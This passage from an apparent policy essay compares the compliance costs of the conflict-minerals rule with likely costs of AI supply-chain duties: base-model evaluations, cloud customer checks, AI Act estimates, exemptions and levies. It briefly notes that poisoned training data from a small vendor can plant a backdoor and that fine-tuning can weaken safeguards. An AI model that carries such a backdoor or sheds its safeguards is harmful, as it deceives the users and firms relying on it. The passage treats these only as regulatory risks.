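The manufacturers still have to find out which smelters they use. The accounting firm EY analysed first-year reports and found that companies surveyed about 2,500 suppliers on average, according to Posner's summary. If each reply takes half an hour of staff time at $50 an hour, as NAM assumed, the questionnaires cost a manufacturer $62,500, or 19 times its share of the audit costs. This helps explain why staff time was the largest cost in Tulane's survey.

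Due diligence on base models could be cheaper, because a company that adapts one usually knows which model it downloaded. If 1,000 companies using the same model split the cost of a $500,000 independent evaluation equally, each would pay $500. But every adapted version may need some separate testing, since further training can weaken safeguards. Sharing costs would save less on datasets, because there are more of them and each has fewer buyers.

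### What AI duties might cost

It is too early to know what data centres will spend on complying with the November 2026 rule on remote access, but a rough calculation suggests that thorough customer checks are affordable only for large rentals. If a cloud provider spends 80 hours, at $100 an hour, checking who owns a customer and what it plans to do, the check costs $8,000. If each H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, a customer renting 760 of them for a year pays about $13.3 million, so the check adds 0.06%. A customer renting eight chips for a month pays about $11,700, so the same check would add 68%.

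When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for building and testing its products, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The estimates don't cover the documentation duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

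Setting up such a system costs about as much as small companies spent complying with the minerals rule. The table shows what a fixed cost of $190,000 would mean for three developers with hypothetical budgets.

| Developer | Annual budget | Cost as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | 0.002% |
| Start-up adapting a base model | $2 million | 9.5% |
| Volunteer open-weight project | $20,000 | 950% |

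The start-up might have to do without an engineer, and the volunteers would have to do the paperwork themselves. Tulane's survey implies a rate of about $70 an hour, so $190,000 of compliance work would take about 2,700 hours. Five volunteers each working five hours a week would need about two years, and would probably abandon the project or publish it anonymously.

A frontier developer would do more work than in this example, because it has more suppliers, models and tests to document. But its compliance costs would have to be 5,000 times as high to take up the same share of its budget as compliance takes up of the start-up's.

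### What each remedy lets through

Lawmakers usually spare small companies compliance costs by exempting those below a size threshold. When harm grows with volume, the exempt companies cause little of it, which is why the EU's minerals regulation can exempt most importers. A size threshold works badly for poisoned data, because even a tiny vendor can supply enough documents to plant a backdoor.

Shared templates make compliance cheaper without exempting any company. A start-up could answer one standard set of questions about its base model, data and tests, and send the answers to every customer. But companies may fill in the form without investigating anything. In the second year of the minerals rule, 58% of the companies that filed full reports didn't name their smelters, although most organised those reports around the OECD's five steps. A template would work better if it included details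 a customer can check, such as the hash of the base model.

Exemptions for open-source projects, such as the one in the AI Act, spare volunteers much of the paperwork. They also cover popular free models that may have hidden flaws. A licence is a poor guide to whether a developer can afford to comply, since a company like Moonshot and a group of students can both publish open weights.

A better dividing line would be whether a company earns money from the model. The volunteers could publish what they know, and companies that sell products based on their work would pay for the testing. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers to check the free components they use. A regulator could charge the companies a levy to fund one evaluation of each widely used model, so that they don't each have to test it separately.

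The minerals industry already does this on a small scale. Members of the Responsible Minerals Initiative contribute to funds that can cover a smelter's first audit, but the contributions are voluntary and little of the money reaches the mines. A compulsory levy on commercial users would be more dependable, but it would still raise no money from a free model that criminals use and no company sells.
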